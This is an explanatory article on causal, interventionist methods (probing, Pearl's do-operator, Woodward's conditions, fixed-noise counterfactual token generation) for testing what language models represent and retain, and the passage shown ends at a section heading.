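# Counterfactual and interventionist tests of what language models represent and retain

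## What it takes to show that a language model represents or retains something

Counterfactual and interventionist tests are experiments on language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. To find out what information a model has and how it uses that information, an evaluator changes one thing about its input, task, stored notes or internal workings and measures how its behaviour changes. The logic of the tests comes from theories of causation, mainly those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward.

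### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in a text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which a model might split into "cam", "emb" and "ert". The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get different answers, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the model represents or retains.

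The prompt is the text given to the model. In a chat assistant, the software combines the user's latest message with the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the user has supplied. The context window is the most text the model can process at once. When a conversation exceeds it, the software has to drop or summarise the older part.

A language model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, often many billions of them, are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use, so they are the same for every user. Nearly all current models use a design called the Transformer, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière 2024) explains that the most common variety gets its weights by training to predict the next word in text. Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, when it applies the weights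 to a particular prompt, so they differ with every prompt. Many assistants also have an external memory, such as a file of notes that the software saves from one conversation and pastes into the prompt of the next.

### One answer, several explanations

Suppose a user tells an assistant that an appointment has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, and later asks which day it is on. If the assistant answers "Thursday", that answer alone does not show that it retained what the user said.

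Perhaps it did, but the answer has at least four possible explanations. The user's message may still be in the conversation history, where the model can read it. The software may have saved a note ("appointment: Thursday") and put it into the prompt. The model may infer the day from other text, such as a later message in which the user turns down lunch on Thursday because of the dentist. Or it may guess. A blind guess among the five working days is right one time in five, or one time in four if the prompt still shows that the appointment is no longer on Tuesday.

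Repeating the same question does not help much. A model that guesses at random among five days will be right three times in a row less than 1% of the time, but a model that always answers "Thursday" will be right every time if the correct day is Thursday. The evaluator has to vary the day across many invented users before a high score is evidence that the model retained it.

The appointment is a useful test case because no model's training data contains it. With public facts and well-known puzzles, the model may always be reproducing memorised text. Millière and Buckner treat memorisation as the null hypothesis, which an evaluator must rule out first. Sometimes behaviour alone makes it implausible. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts of the board game Othello, given only as lists of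 moves. The model played legal moves 99.99% of the time. After retraining on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, it still did so 99.98% of the time, including in positions it could not have seen, which a table of memorised positions would not explain. Yetman takes the result to strongly suggest that the model does something better than memorisation, but not to show what it does.

Behavioural evidence alone does not settle how a language model produces its answers, because two systems can give the same answers in quite different ways. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024), Millière and Buckner cite tests of whether a model can track other people's false beliefs. GPT-3, an older model, scored about as well as nine-year-old children, but did much worse when another researcher made small changes to the stories.

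### Probing and its limit

Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a model's activations. To probe for the appointment day, an evaluator could write a thousand conversations that differ in the day, run the model on each, and record the activations at one layer just before the answer. The evaluator would then train the probe on 800 of these recordings and test it on the other 200. If the probe predicts the right day for 95% of the test recordings, compared with 20% for guessing, the activations carry information about the day.

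*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes many such findings from between 2016 and 2019. Many of them concerned grammar, but it was less clear what they showed about the models.

Part of the difficulty is that a flexible enough probe can learn a great deal by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore also trained probes to predict arbitrary labels, which the probe could learn but the model could not have. A probe that does well on the real property and badly on the arbitrary labels is better evidence about the model than one that does well on both.

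Even a well-chosen probe shows only that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

Probes can find information in a model's activations that was no help in the task the model was trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet probes could identify the tense of new sentences from the models' activations about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common tense, and they did no better on models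 whose training data mixed the tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, since accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63% when the starting vectors were random.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from the activations of BERT, an early Transformer that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. A probe could read fine-grained parts of speech about equally well (90%), but removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56%, so some of the drop came from general damage to the activations, but the rest suggests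 that BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words. Across the six properties studied, how well a probe could read a property was almost unrelated to how much removing it lowered accuracy.

Why would a probe find something the model ignores? Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace one cause to the arithmetic of fitting. A linear probe puts a weight on each direction in the space of activations, a direction being a fixed combination of those numbers. Along each of the main axes on which the activations vary, the weight comes out as

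w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activations along that axis and the property, σ² is their variance along it, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, λ is zero. If the activations hardly vary along some axis, σ² is then tiny, and even a chance covariance gets an enormous weight. The probe ends up pointing at faint directions that do nothing.

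One experiment tested probes for people's years of birth in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The probe without a penalty fitted the data best, but copying the value along its direction from one person to another did not change the decade the model predicted. The error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A penalised probe fitted the data worse, but editing along its direction reduced the error to 7.1, so that direction partly affected the model's predictions. Testing on fresh data, the usual safeguard, exposed the ineffective probe on Llama but not on a small toy model, where the unpenalised probe was more accurate on new cases than the penalised one even though editing along its direction still had no effect.

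A single probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by splitting the model's activations into thousands of features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1%.

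A failed probe also doesn't prove that a state plays no part in a model's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), Huang and Chang report on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, they found activations that affected the count even though a probe could barely read it from them. In the final layers, a probe easily read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

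### Three conditions for representation

In machine learning, people often call any internal state of a network a "representation", so the label alone doesn't show that the state represents anything in particular. Philosophers of cognitive science such as Nicholas Shea use a stricter sense, in which representations explain why a system succeeds at a task and misrepresentations explain why it fails. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from this tradition and explains how to test each of them on a language model. The state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the state to be wrong about the property.

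Probing bears on the first condition. The relevant quantity is mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the model's activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the appointment is equally likely to fall on any of five days, H(Z) is about 2.32 bits. A probe's cross-entropy, the standard measure of its average error, can never be lower than H(Z | h). So if a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, the activations carry at least 2.32 − 0.5 = 1.82 bits of information about the day.

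Something can carry information in this sense without any system using it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. The second condition excludes such cases, and only a change to the state can test it. Harding proposes reducing the information about the property, leaving the other information in the state as it was, and checking whether performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing information about singular and plural leaves the two verbs at 50% each, that is evidence that the model used the information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the change has damaged something else. In the appointment case, if the assistant used the information about Thursday, removing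 it should spread the probability over the days of the week. If the assistant starts answering in French instead, the test doesn't show whether it used that information.

The third condition is the least intuitive. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information by itself cannot be false, because whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history is true of that history. If a state usually occurs with "Thursday" and occasionally with "Tuesday", one could say that it carries the information "Thursday, or occasionally Tuesday", and it would never be mistaken. Error therefore requires a standard, which according to *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of concepts of representation across several sciences, comes from a task or from an assumption about the format in which a system can use the information. This makes the third condition depend on the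 second. A state is wrong about the day when the rest of the network, processing it in the usual way, proceeds as if the appointment were on a different day from the actual one.

A model can also give a wrong answer either because it represents the wrong thing or because it represents nothing relevant. If the assistant answers "Tuesday" after the day has been changed to Thursday, either its activations hold nothing about the new day and it guessed, or they hold the old day and the rest of the network uses it. Harding's test is to correct the state to Thursday, again leaving everything else alone. If the answer becomes "Thursday", and the change is specific to the day, that supports the second explanation.

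Yetman drops the third condition because an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right still works for a driver who stays on them, and an accurate map held upside down leads its user astray. Yetman instead requires that the state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal part in that behaviour. The map examples show that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure, but they are a weaker objection to Harding's requirement, which is only that error be possible. That requirement is useful to an evaluator because it yields a prediction that the other two conditions do not, namely that putting the wrong day into the state should cause the assistant to make the mistakes expected for that day.

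Yetman's other objection, which is more useful in practice, is that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, whereas a map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two places in the city. By the same reasoning, a state that represents the appointment should affect the assistant's response when the user asks which day it is on, when the user asks for a reminder the evening before, and when a colleague proposes lunch on Thursday. This does not settle whether the assistant believes anything.

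### Retention and reconstruction

The question of whether a model has retained a user's message arises only once the message is no longer in the prompt. A model retains a piece of information in some store when the original source is gone, nothing outside that store still holds the information, the information cannot be inferred from what is left, and the model still does better than guessing.

A claim that a language model has retained a fact should identify where the fact was stored. It could be in a note, a summary, activations that the software kept from earlier processing, or weights that further training has changed. If the weights are fixed and the software supplies nothing saved from last week's conversation, a model that correctly answers "Thursday" when asked about a message from that conversation must have inferred the answer or guessed it by luck.

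Evaluators can easily overlook other carriers of the fact. If the assistant replied "Noted, Thursday at three", that reply stays in the history after the evaluator deletes the user's message. The test question can also reveal the answer, as in "Is my Thursday appointment still on?" To prevent this, *ConMem* (2026), a method for checking what an assistant should store about its user, requires test questions to call for the stored fact without revealing or paraphrasing it.

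Researchers need to measure how often guessing succeeds rather than assume a rate. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that Yetman describes, a model saw sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names and then had to name new colours. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were shuffled at random. For the appointment, a suitable baseline is a copy of the same model with the same remaining text and the same question, but with the store empty. That copy's score measures what inference and guessing can achieve together.

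Two hard cases show what the definition implies. In the first, the original message is gone and the notes are empty, but a later message, dated Tuesday, says "I can't do lunch the day after tomorrow, I've got my appointment". The model answers "Thursday". This is reconstruction, because the model has worked out the day from the later message, and the copy with the empty store would do just as well. In the second, the later message says only that the appointment is "at the end of the week, Thursday or Friday". A model that has retained nothing will then be right half the time, so a score of 50% would be no evidence of retention, although it is far above the one in five expected from guessing without clues.

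The second case is a fact the model encodes but never uses. Suppose a probe easily decodes "Thursday" from the kept activations, but the assistant still answers at chance. The information has survived, but only the probe can recover it, so it doesn't count as retained under the fourth part of the definition. This conclusion depends on the range of tasks tested. An assistant that fails on "Which day is my appointment?" may succeed on "List my commitments this week", and one such success, checked against the baseline, is enough to show that the fact was available all along. Elazar and colleagues similarly limited their claim about phrase boundaries to BERT not using them to predict words at the layer they edited, since it may well have used them earlier.

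### Why both questions call for interventions

To say that a model uses a state is to say that its answer would have been different had the state been different. To say that it retained a fact in its notes is to say that without the notes it would have done no better than the copy with the empty store. Watching the model give its answer, however often, does not reveal what it would have done otherwise. Deleting things does. If only one of the four explanations of "Thursday" is at work, each predicts a different pattern:

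| Source of the answer | Delete the user's message | Delete the saved note | Delete the other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Falls to chance | No change | No change |
| Saved note | No change | Falls to chance | No change |
| Inference from other text | No change | No change | Falls to chance |
| Guessing | No change | No change | No change |

If the day appears in both the history and a note, deleting only one of them changes nothing, so the assistant seems to be guessing. The evaluator therefore has to delete them both separately and together.

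To learn what the note contributes, the evaluator has to remove it from conversations that would otherwise have had one. Comparing real conversations with and without notes doesn't isolate the note's effect, because notes aren't missing at random. The software may save a note only when a user states a fact clearly or repeats it, and a clear or repeated statement also makes the day easier to find in the history. In that case, the conversations without notes would have had worse answers anyway.

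## Interventions and counterfactuals in Pearl and Woodward

Pearl's theory of causation distinguishes mathematically between finding a conversation that has no saved note and deleting the note. Woodward's theory sets conditions that an experimenter's manipulation must meet before its results reveal anything about causes. Language models add a complication because each answer depends partly on a random draw.

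### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the "parents" of Xᵢ, the other variables in the model that directly cause it. Uᵢ is a noise term for everything else that affects Xᵢ, and the model includes a probability distribution for Uᵢ. Given values for the noise terms, the equations determine all the other variables. Each equation runs in one direction, from causes to effect, so rearranging it as in algebra would lose its causal meaning.

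Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant gives more detail about drug dosages to people who mention being a doctor. In the (invented) chat logs, half of all prompts use technical language. Of the technical prompts, 80% mention being a doctor, compared with 20% of the plain ones. The assistant gives dosage detail in reply to 70% of technical prompts and 30% of plain ones, whatever the user's job. Write T for technical wording, M for the mention and D for dosage detail, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If each noise term is an independent random number between 0 and 1, these equations fit the logs:

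- T = 1 if U_T is below 0.5.
- M = 1 if U_M is below 0.8 (for technical prompts) or 0.2 (for plain ones).
- D = 1 if U_D is below 0.7 (for technical prompts) or 0.3 (for plain ones).

M does not appear in the equation for D, so the mention has no effect on the answer. Someone who only counted cases in the logs would still see a large difference. In 500 of 1,000 conversations, the user mentions being a doctor; 400 of these are technical and 100 are plain. The assistant gives dosage detail in 280 of the technical ones and 30 of the plain ones, or 62% of the 500. In the 500 conversations without the mention, it gives dosage detail in 70 of 100 technical ones and 120 of 400 plain ones, or 38%. People who write technically mention being doctors more often, and they get dosage detail more often because of how they write.

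Pearl's do-operator, written do(M = 1), stands for setting M to 1 from outside. Mathematically, it deletes the equation for M, puts M = 1 in its place and leaves the other equations alone. As Woodward explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, this assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which someone could disrupt without disturbing the rest. Technical prompts still make up half of the total after the change, so

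P(D = 1 | do(M = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

Setting M to 0 gives 0.5 as well, whereas conditioning on the mention gave P(D = 1 | M = 1) = 0.62. To carry out the interventions, the developer would run the model once with "I'm a doctor" inserted into every logged prompt that lacks it, and once with the mention deleted from every prompt. About half of the answers in each run would contain dosage detail.

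The operator also distinguishes causes from effects. If an assistant's reply gives the appointment as Friday, a reader will infer that the user's message probably said Friday too, but an evaluator who overwrites the reply with "Friday" does not change the user's message.

Sometimes the logs alone are enough to work out what an intervention would do. The developer can compare prompts with the same wording and then average over the two kinds of wording:

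P(D | do(M = m)) = Σₜ P(D | M = m, T = t) × P(T = t)

With or without the mention, 70% of technical prompts and 30% of plain prompts get dosage detail, so the average is again 50% either way. Comparing prompts within each group works because wording is the only thing that influences both the mention and the answer. If the user's country also influenced both and the logs did not record it, the result could be wrong, and the developer would have to edit prompts instead. Much of Pearl's work consists of rules for telling these two situations apart.

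### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, complain that research on language models often uses his terms loosely, especially "counterfactual". For the appointment, the levels look like this:

| Level | Question about the saved note |
|---|---|
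| Association | In past conversations that had a note, how often did the assistant give the right day? |
| Intervention | How often would it give the right day if an evaluator deleted the note from all of them? |
| Counterfactual | This morning the assistant had a note and answered "Thursday". Would it have answered "Thursday" without the note? |

Data about associations do not in general settle questions about interventions. Woodward's encyclopedia entry shows this with a pair of linear models, which one can adapt to the appointment. Let X be how clearly the user states the day, Y how detailed the saved note is, and Z how accurate the assistant's later answers are. One possible model is

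Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives another:

Y = 2X + U and Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

The two models fit the same logs equally well. In the first model, adding one unit of detail to the note by hand raises accuracy by three units. In the second, it has no effect, and notes and accuracy vary together only because both depend on clarity and on the noise term U, an unrecorded common cause. An evaluator can find out which model is right by editing some notes.

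Knowing the result of every intervention is not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can predict the same results for every possible intervention and still give different answers about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Repeating an experiment shows how often each outcome occurs, but not what the noise behind one outcome would have produced under different conditions.

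### Woodward's four conditions

The do-operator describes an ideal intervention, but it does not help an evaluator decide whether an actual change to a prompt comes close enough to that ideal. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward treats the manipulation as a variable, I, and sets conditions on how it relates to the factor X and the outcome Y. The encyclopedia entry lists four of them. In the doctor example, I is a script that inserts or deletes the mention, X is the mention and Y is the dosage detail.

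The manipulation has to be the only thing that determines X, so it must cut X off from its earlier causes. The script does this if it overrides whatever the user wrote. If it deletes "I'm a doctor" but leaves "on my ward this morning", the user's words still determine whether the prompt identifies a doctor.

An intervention on X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and this is the hardest condition to meet with text. A sentence inserted to mention something also makes the prompt longer and more personal. If the length or tone changes the answer, the evaluator will wrongly attribute the difference to the mention.

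The manipulation also must not have a cause that influences Y by a separate route. An evaluator who adds "I'm a doctor" only where it reads naturally will add it mostly to technical prompts. If it ends up in 80% of the technical prompts and 20% of the plain ones, the comparison is again 62% against 38%, even though the evaluator placed every mention by hand. Choosing at random which prompts get the mention, or running every prompt both with and without it, prevents this.

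Finally, the other causes of Y must keep the values they had, except those that change because of X. For example, if the developer updates the model between the evaluator's runs of the original and edited prompts, the two batches differ in the model as well as the mention.

None of these conditions requires a human being. Earlier philosophers had tried to explain causation through free action, and the encyclopedia entry shows why that fails. A falling barometer predicts a storm because both depend on air pressure. If an experimenter freely chooses to set the needle according to the air pressure, its position will still predict storms without causing them. Conversely, if a software fault dropped the saved note from a random 5% of conversations, a developer could use the fault as a good experiment on the note's effects, even though nobody intended one.

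### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it affects the outcome by a second route, like a thick finger that presses two keys at once. The encyclopedia entry's example is the placebo effect, in which patients who take a drug may recover faster because they expect to, even if the drug itself does nothing. Researchers control for this by giving other patients a dummy pill.

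Prompt edits have a similar problem. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable share. Most of the changes after the gender swap may therefore have come from the rewording rather than from sensitivity to gender.

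Yang and colleagues describe every such edit as a compound treatment, because a variable like gender can only enter a prompt in some particular wording. The edit is precise as a change to the text, since the evaluator knows which tokens changed, but it is fat-handed as an intervention on gender, because the new words also differ from the old ones in other ways that may affect the model's answer. Whether an edit is fat-handed thus depends on what the evaluator claims to have changed. An evaluator needs much less support to claim that replacing these words changes the answer than to claim that the patient's gender does.

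Gender may not have a single effect to measure. Changing "he" to "she" throughout and adding the line "patient gender: female" both set the same variable, but they may produce different answers. Yang and colleagues take three possible remedies from the literature on causal inference: specify the intervention more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across wordings, or estimate an average over wordings. They use a version of the third and test whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than a harmless rewording. Their medical result removes the reason for thinking that gender had a special effect, though it does not prove that gender had none. Using the same approach, they did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

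An effect that passes through X is legitimate, however many steps it takes. For example, the mention may change the answer by making the model treat the user as an expert. Effects along different paths can also cancel out. Suppose the mention makes the model more willing to give figures, which raises the rate of dosage detail by ten percentage points, but also makes it assume that the user already knows them, which lowers the rate by ten points. The total effect is zero, although the mention influences the answer in two ways. To isolate one path, the evaluator has to hold the other fixed with a separate intervention, which requires being able to set each independently (a condition called independent fixability).

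### How Pearl and Woodward differ

Pearl wants a calculus that researchers can use to work out, from a causal model and some data, what an intervention would do, or to establish that the data are insufficient to determine this. Woodward is concerned with what causal claims mean. He takes "X causes Y" to mean roughly that some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some background circumstances.

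Woodward does not simply adopt Pearl's do-operator, because using it to define causation threatens to be circular. In Pearl's scheme, an intervention on X leaves every other mechanism intact, including any that leads from X to Y. This is harmless in a calculation, where the equations are already written down. In a definition of causation, however, one would have to know how X affects Y before one could say what counts as an intervention on X. Woodward's four conditions leave out the link between X and Y. They still mention other causal relations, so they don't define causation in non-causal terms, but an experimenter can check them without knowing the result in advance. For example, the developer can make sure that the script picks prompts at random without knowing whether doctors get more detail.

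Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. Pearl's causal effect is the distribution of Y after an intervention, which in the doctor example is a 50% chance of dosage detail. That figure includes detail the assistant gives for other reasons. Woodward's is the difference in Y between two interventions against a stated background, here 50% − 50% = 0. The background matters because the mention might have an effect on another model or with another system prompt. A causal relation's invariance is the extent to which it holds under such changes.

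Pearl and Woodward also disagree about interventions that nobody could carry out. Pearl can usually set a variable to any value without asking how that could happen. Woodward requires an intervention to be possible in some sense, though not necessarily physically possible. For example, any massive object that moved the moon would probably also affect the tides directly. Woodward still accepts that the moon's gravity causes the tides, because Newtonian physics allows one to calculate what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed.

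Evaluators of language models can't make a prompt more formal without changing any of its words, and they have no theory comparable to Newton's to predict what a model would do if only the formality changed. So they have to try several imperfect edits and see whether the results agree.

### What one sampled answer would have been

The questions so far have been about rates, but people often ask about a single answer. Suppose a user mentioned being a doctor and asked whether two drugs are safe to combine, and the assistant answered "yes". The probability of "yes" was 0.6, and it would have been 0.3 without the mention. Would the assistant still have said "yes" if this user had not mentioned being a doctor?

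One way to find out is to delete the mention and run the prompt again. The assistant will then answer "yes" 30% of the time. But each run makes a new random draw, so the result doesn't depend on how the original draw came out.

Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps. *Abduction* means working out what the actual outcome reveals about the noise, *action* means making the intervention, and *prediction* means computing the outcome with the new equations and the old noise. Imagine that the software draws a number u between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if u is below the probability of "yes". Since the answer was "yes", u must have been below 0.6, and every value in that range is equally likely. Deleting the mention lowers the threshold to 0.3. Half of the values below 0.6 are also below 0.3, so the probability that the answer would still have been "yes" is

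0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

If the software had recorded u, the counterfactual would have a definite answer. The assistant would still have said "yes" if u was 0.2, but "no" if u was 0.5. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency also belong to this third level. They measure how likely it is that a factor was needed for an outcome, or was enough to produce it.

The figures 0.5 and 0.3 are consistent because 0.5 applies only to cases where the original answer was "yes". If the original answer was "no", u was at least 0.6, and the answer would still have been "no" with a lower threshold. Averaging over both cases gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same rate as rerunning the edited prompt.

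### Holding the sampling noise fixed

A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and it does so again for every token of the answer. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel and colleagues independently proposed the same way of extending Pearl's method to this case. They use the Gumbel-max trick, which draws a separate random number gₜ for each token t from a bell-shaped, slightly lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. The sampler adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability pₜ and picks the token with the highest total:

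chosen token = argmaxₜ (log pₜ + gₜ)

Over many draws, each token's frequency matches its probability. To compute a counterfactual, the evaluator keeps the same random numbers, edits the prompt so that the probabilities change, and checks which token now has the highest total. When there are only two possible answers, this method gives 0.5, the same result as the single threshold.

The method has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the original only if the edit multiplies that token's probability by a larger factor than the original's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If an edit raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the counterfactual token must be A, whereas a fresh draw would produce B 30% of the time.

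Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step of the original answer and reuse it. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer which random numbers could have produced a finished text, so their method works even when nobody saved them. They also apply it to changes inside the network.

Reusing the noise lets the evaluator separate the effect of an edit from the randomness of sampling. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. When they reused the old noise, the next sentence stayed the same word for word, but Maeve later wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Since the noise had not changed, the new name must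 have caused the difference. Across 4,000 edited answers to users' questions, answers generated with the old noise were also closer to the originals than answers generated with new noise.

In another test, the researchers had the model invent census records for 114 people. The men and women had the same median income. When the researchers changed a person's sex but reused the same random numbers, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Enough reruns with new random numbers could also have revealed an average difference, but they would not have paired each person with a counterpart generated from the same ones.

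Ravfogel and colleagues used their version to look for side effects of editing a model. They applied an editing method to OpenAI's GPT-2 XL that was meant to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome and nothing else. They then generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, and 54.6% of these versions placed it in Rome. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from "Bernard le Gendre" in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108, both of which are wrong.

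### Beckers's case for running the edited prompt

The weakness of the fixed-noise method is that its result depends on how the sampler uses the noise, which the model's probabilities don't determine. Suppose an assistant gives Tuesday a probability of 0.1, Thursday 0.6 and Friday 0.3, and it answers "Thursday". An edit then changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The probability that the answer would still have been "Thursday" with the same noise depends on the sampler.

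If the sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and goes through the days in calendar order, "Thursday" corresponds to numbers from 0.1 to 0.7 before the edit and from 0.3 to 0.9 after it. Two thirds of the original range still gives "Thursday", so the probability that the answer stays "Thursday" is 67%. If the list starts with Thursday instead, the range is 0 to 0.6 both times and the probability is 100%. The Gumbel method gives 83%, and rerunning the edited prompt gives 60%. These samplers don't differ in how often they produce each answer, either before or after the edit.

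Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, constructs two causal models that have the same probabilities for every prompt but disagree completely about how the edit would have affected an observed answer. In one model the answer would certainly have changed, and in the other it certainly would not have.

Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the probabilities do not determine the sampler. They defend theirs using a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option has a fixed value plus independent noise and the option with the highest total is chosen. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes this scheme match a language model's probabilities. The Gumbel method also avoids the arbitrary dependence on the order of a list. This is a good reason to prefer it to the single random number, but it does not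 show that a language model's noise has to work in Thurstone's way.

Beckers proposes what he calls the simple semantics. To find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt, one runs the model on that prompt:

P*(y* | y, x, x*) = P(y* | x*)

Here x and y are the actual prompt and answer, x* is the edited prompt, y* is a possible answer to it, and P* is the counterfactual probability. The actual answer y does not appear on the right-hand side because Beckers treats the choice of each token as real chance and so puts no hidden noise into the model. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so editing the prompt changes the conditions for every draw, and the actual draws provide no information about draws under the new conditions. The counterfactual probability in the example of the two drugs is therefore 0.3.

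One of his arguments concerns what people mean by a language model. Many computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value such as the time of day. If that value counted as part of the model, what the model would have said to a different prompt could depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday. People who ask about a model's behaviour don't care about such details. The Gumbel method also departs from the actual implementation, since it replaces the usual sampler with one designed to give stable counterfactuals.

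Beckers also objects to the preference for answers close to the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents (2025)* notes that the Gumbel method always increases the probability of the observed token, for example raising "yes" from 0.3 to 0.5. This helps someone who wants to change a few words of a text and keep the rest, but hinders someone looking for a small change to a prompt that leads to a very different answer. Many explanations of AI decisions rely on finding such changes. In one of Beckers's examples, a variable takes one of 1,000 values with equal probability, whatever the input. Counterfactual stability nevertheless implies that a different input would certainly have produced the same value.

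The simple semantics is also easier to apply, because anyone who can send prompts to a commercial model can run an edited one, while few people outside the company can control its sampler. But Beckers does not regard the methods as rivals. He shows that one can add a preference for stability to the simple semantics as an explicit restriction on the possible answers. He also cites follow-up work by Benz and colleagues, who found that sharing noise between models lets researchers compare their quality with fewer samples.

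For most questions about a model's behaviour, Beckers's approach seems the better default because it needs no assumption about the sampler. A developer who has recorded the random numbers can still ask what the same software would have produced with the same numbers. That question has a definite answer, but it is about the model and its sampler together. The two approaches agree when a model always picks the most probable token, because it then makes no random draw.

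### What most evaluations estimate

Most evaluations described as counterfactual estimate interventional rates. Ravfogel and colleagues make this point about research that changes a model's internal workings, and it also applies to tests in which an evaluator edits a prompt, runs the model again and reports how often the answers change. These tests do not condition on the noise behind any particular answer, but they do not need to when the question is about rates. If deleting the mention lowers the share of "yes" answers from 60% to 30%, the mention raises that share by 30 percentage points, whichever theory of sampling noise is correct.

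The distinction does matter for flip rates, which measure how often the answer differs between the original and the edited prompt. If a model says "yes" with probability 0.6, two independent runs of the same prompt will give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If an edit lowers the probability to 0.3, the flip rate rises to 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), a difference of six points, even though the edit halved the rate of "yes". If both runs use the same sampling noise, the flip rate is zero without the edit and 30% with it. Evaluators who cannot control the sampler should therefore run each version of the prompt many times and compare the rates of each answer.

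## Minimality, the rule to change nothing but the factor under test

An edit is minimal when it changes the factor under test and nothing else that affects the outcome. This follows from two of Woodward's conditions on interventions. An intervention must affect the outcome only through its target, and it must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged, except those that change because the target did. Suppose an evaluator changes "Thursday" to "Friday" in a user's message about an appointment and also makes the wording ruder. If rudeness affects the answer, the edit breaks both conditions. If the assistant mentions the weekend because the appointment is now on a Friday, that doesn't break either condition, since the change of day caused the mention. The edit can also add an extra space, as long as the space doesn't affect the answer.

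This requirement has several names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls a change that meets it "surgical". Linguists test models on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one feature, such as "the dog barks" and "the dog bark". Researchers who edit activations call it selectivity.

### Two other meanings of "minimal"

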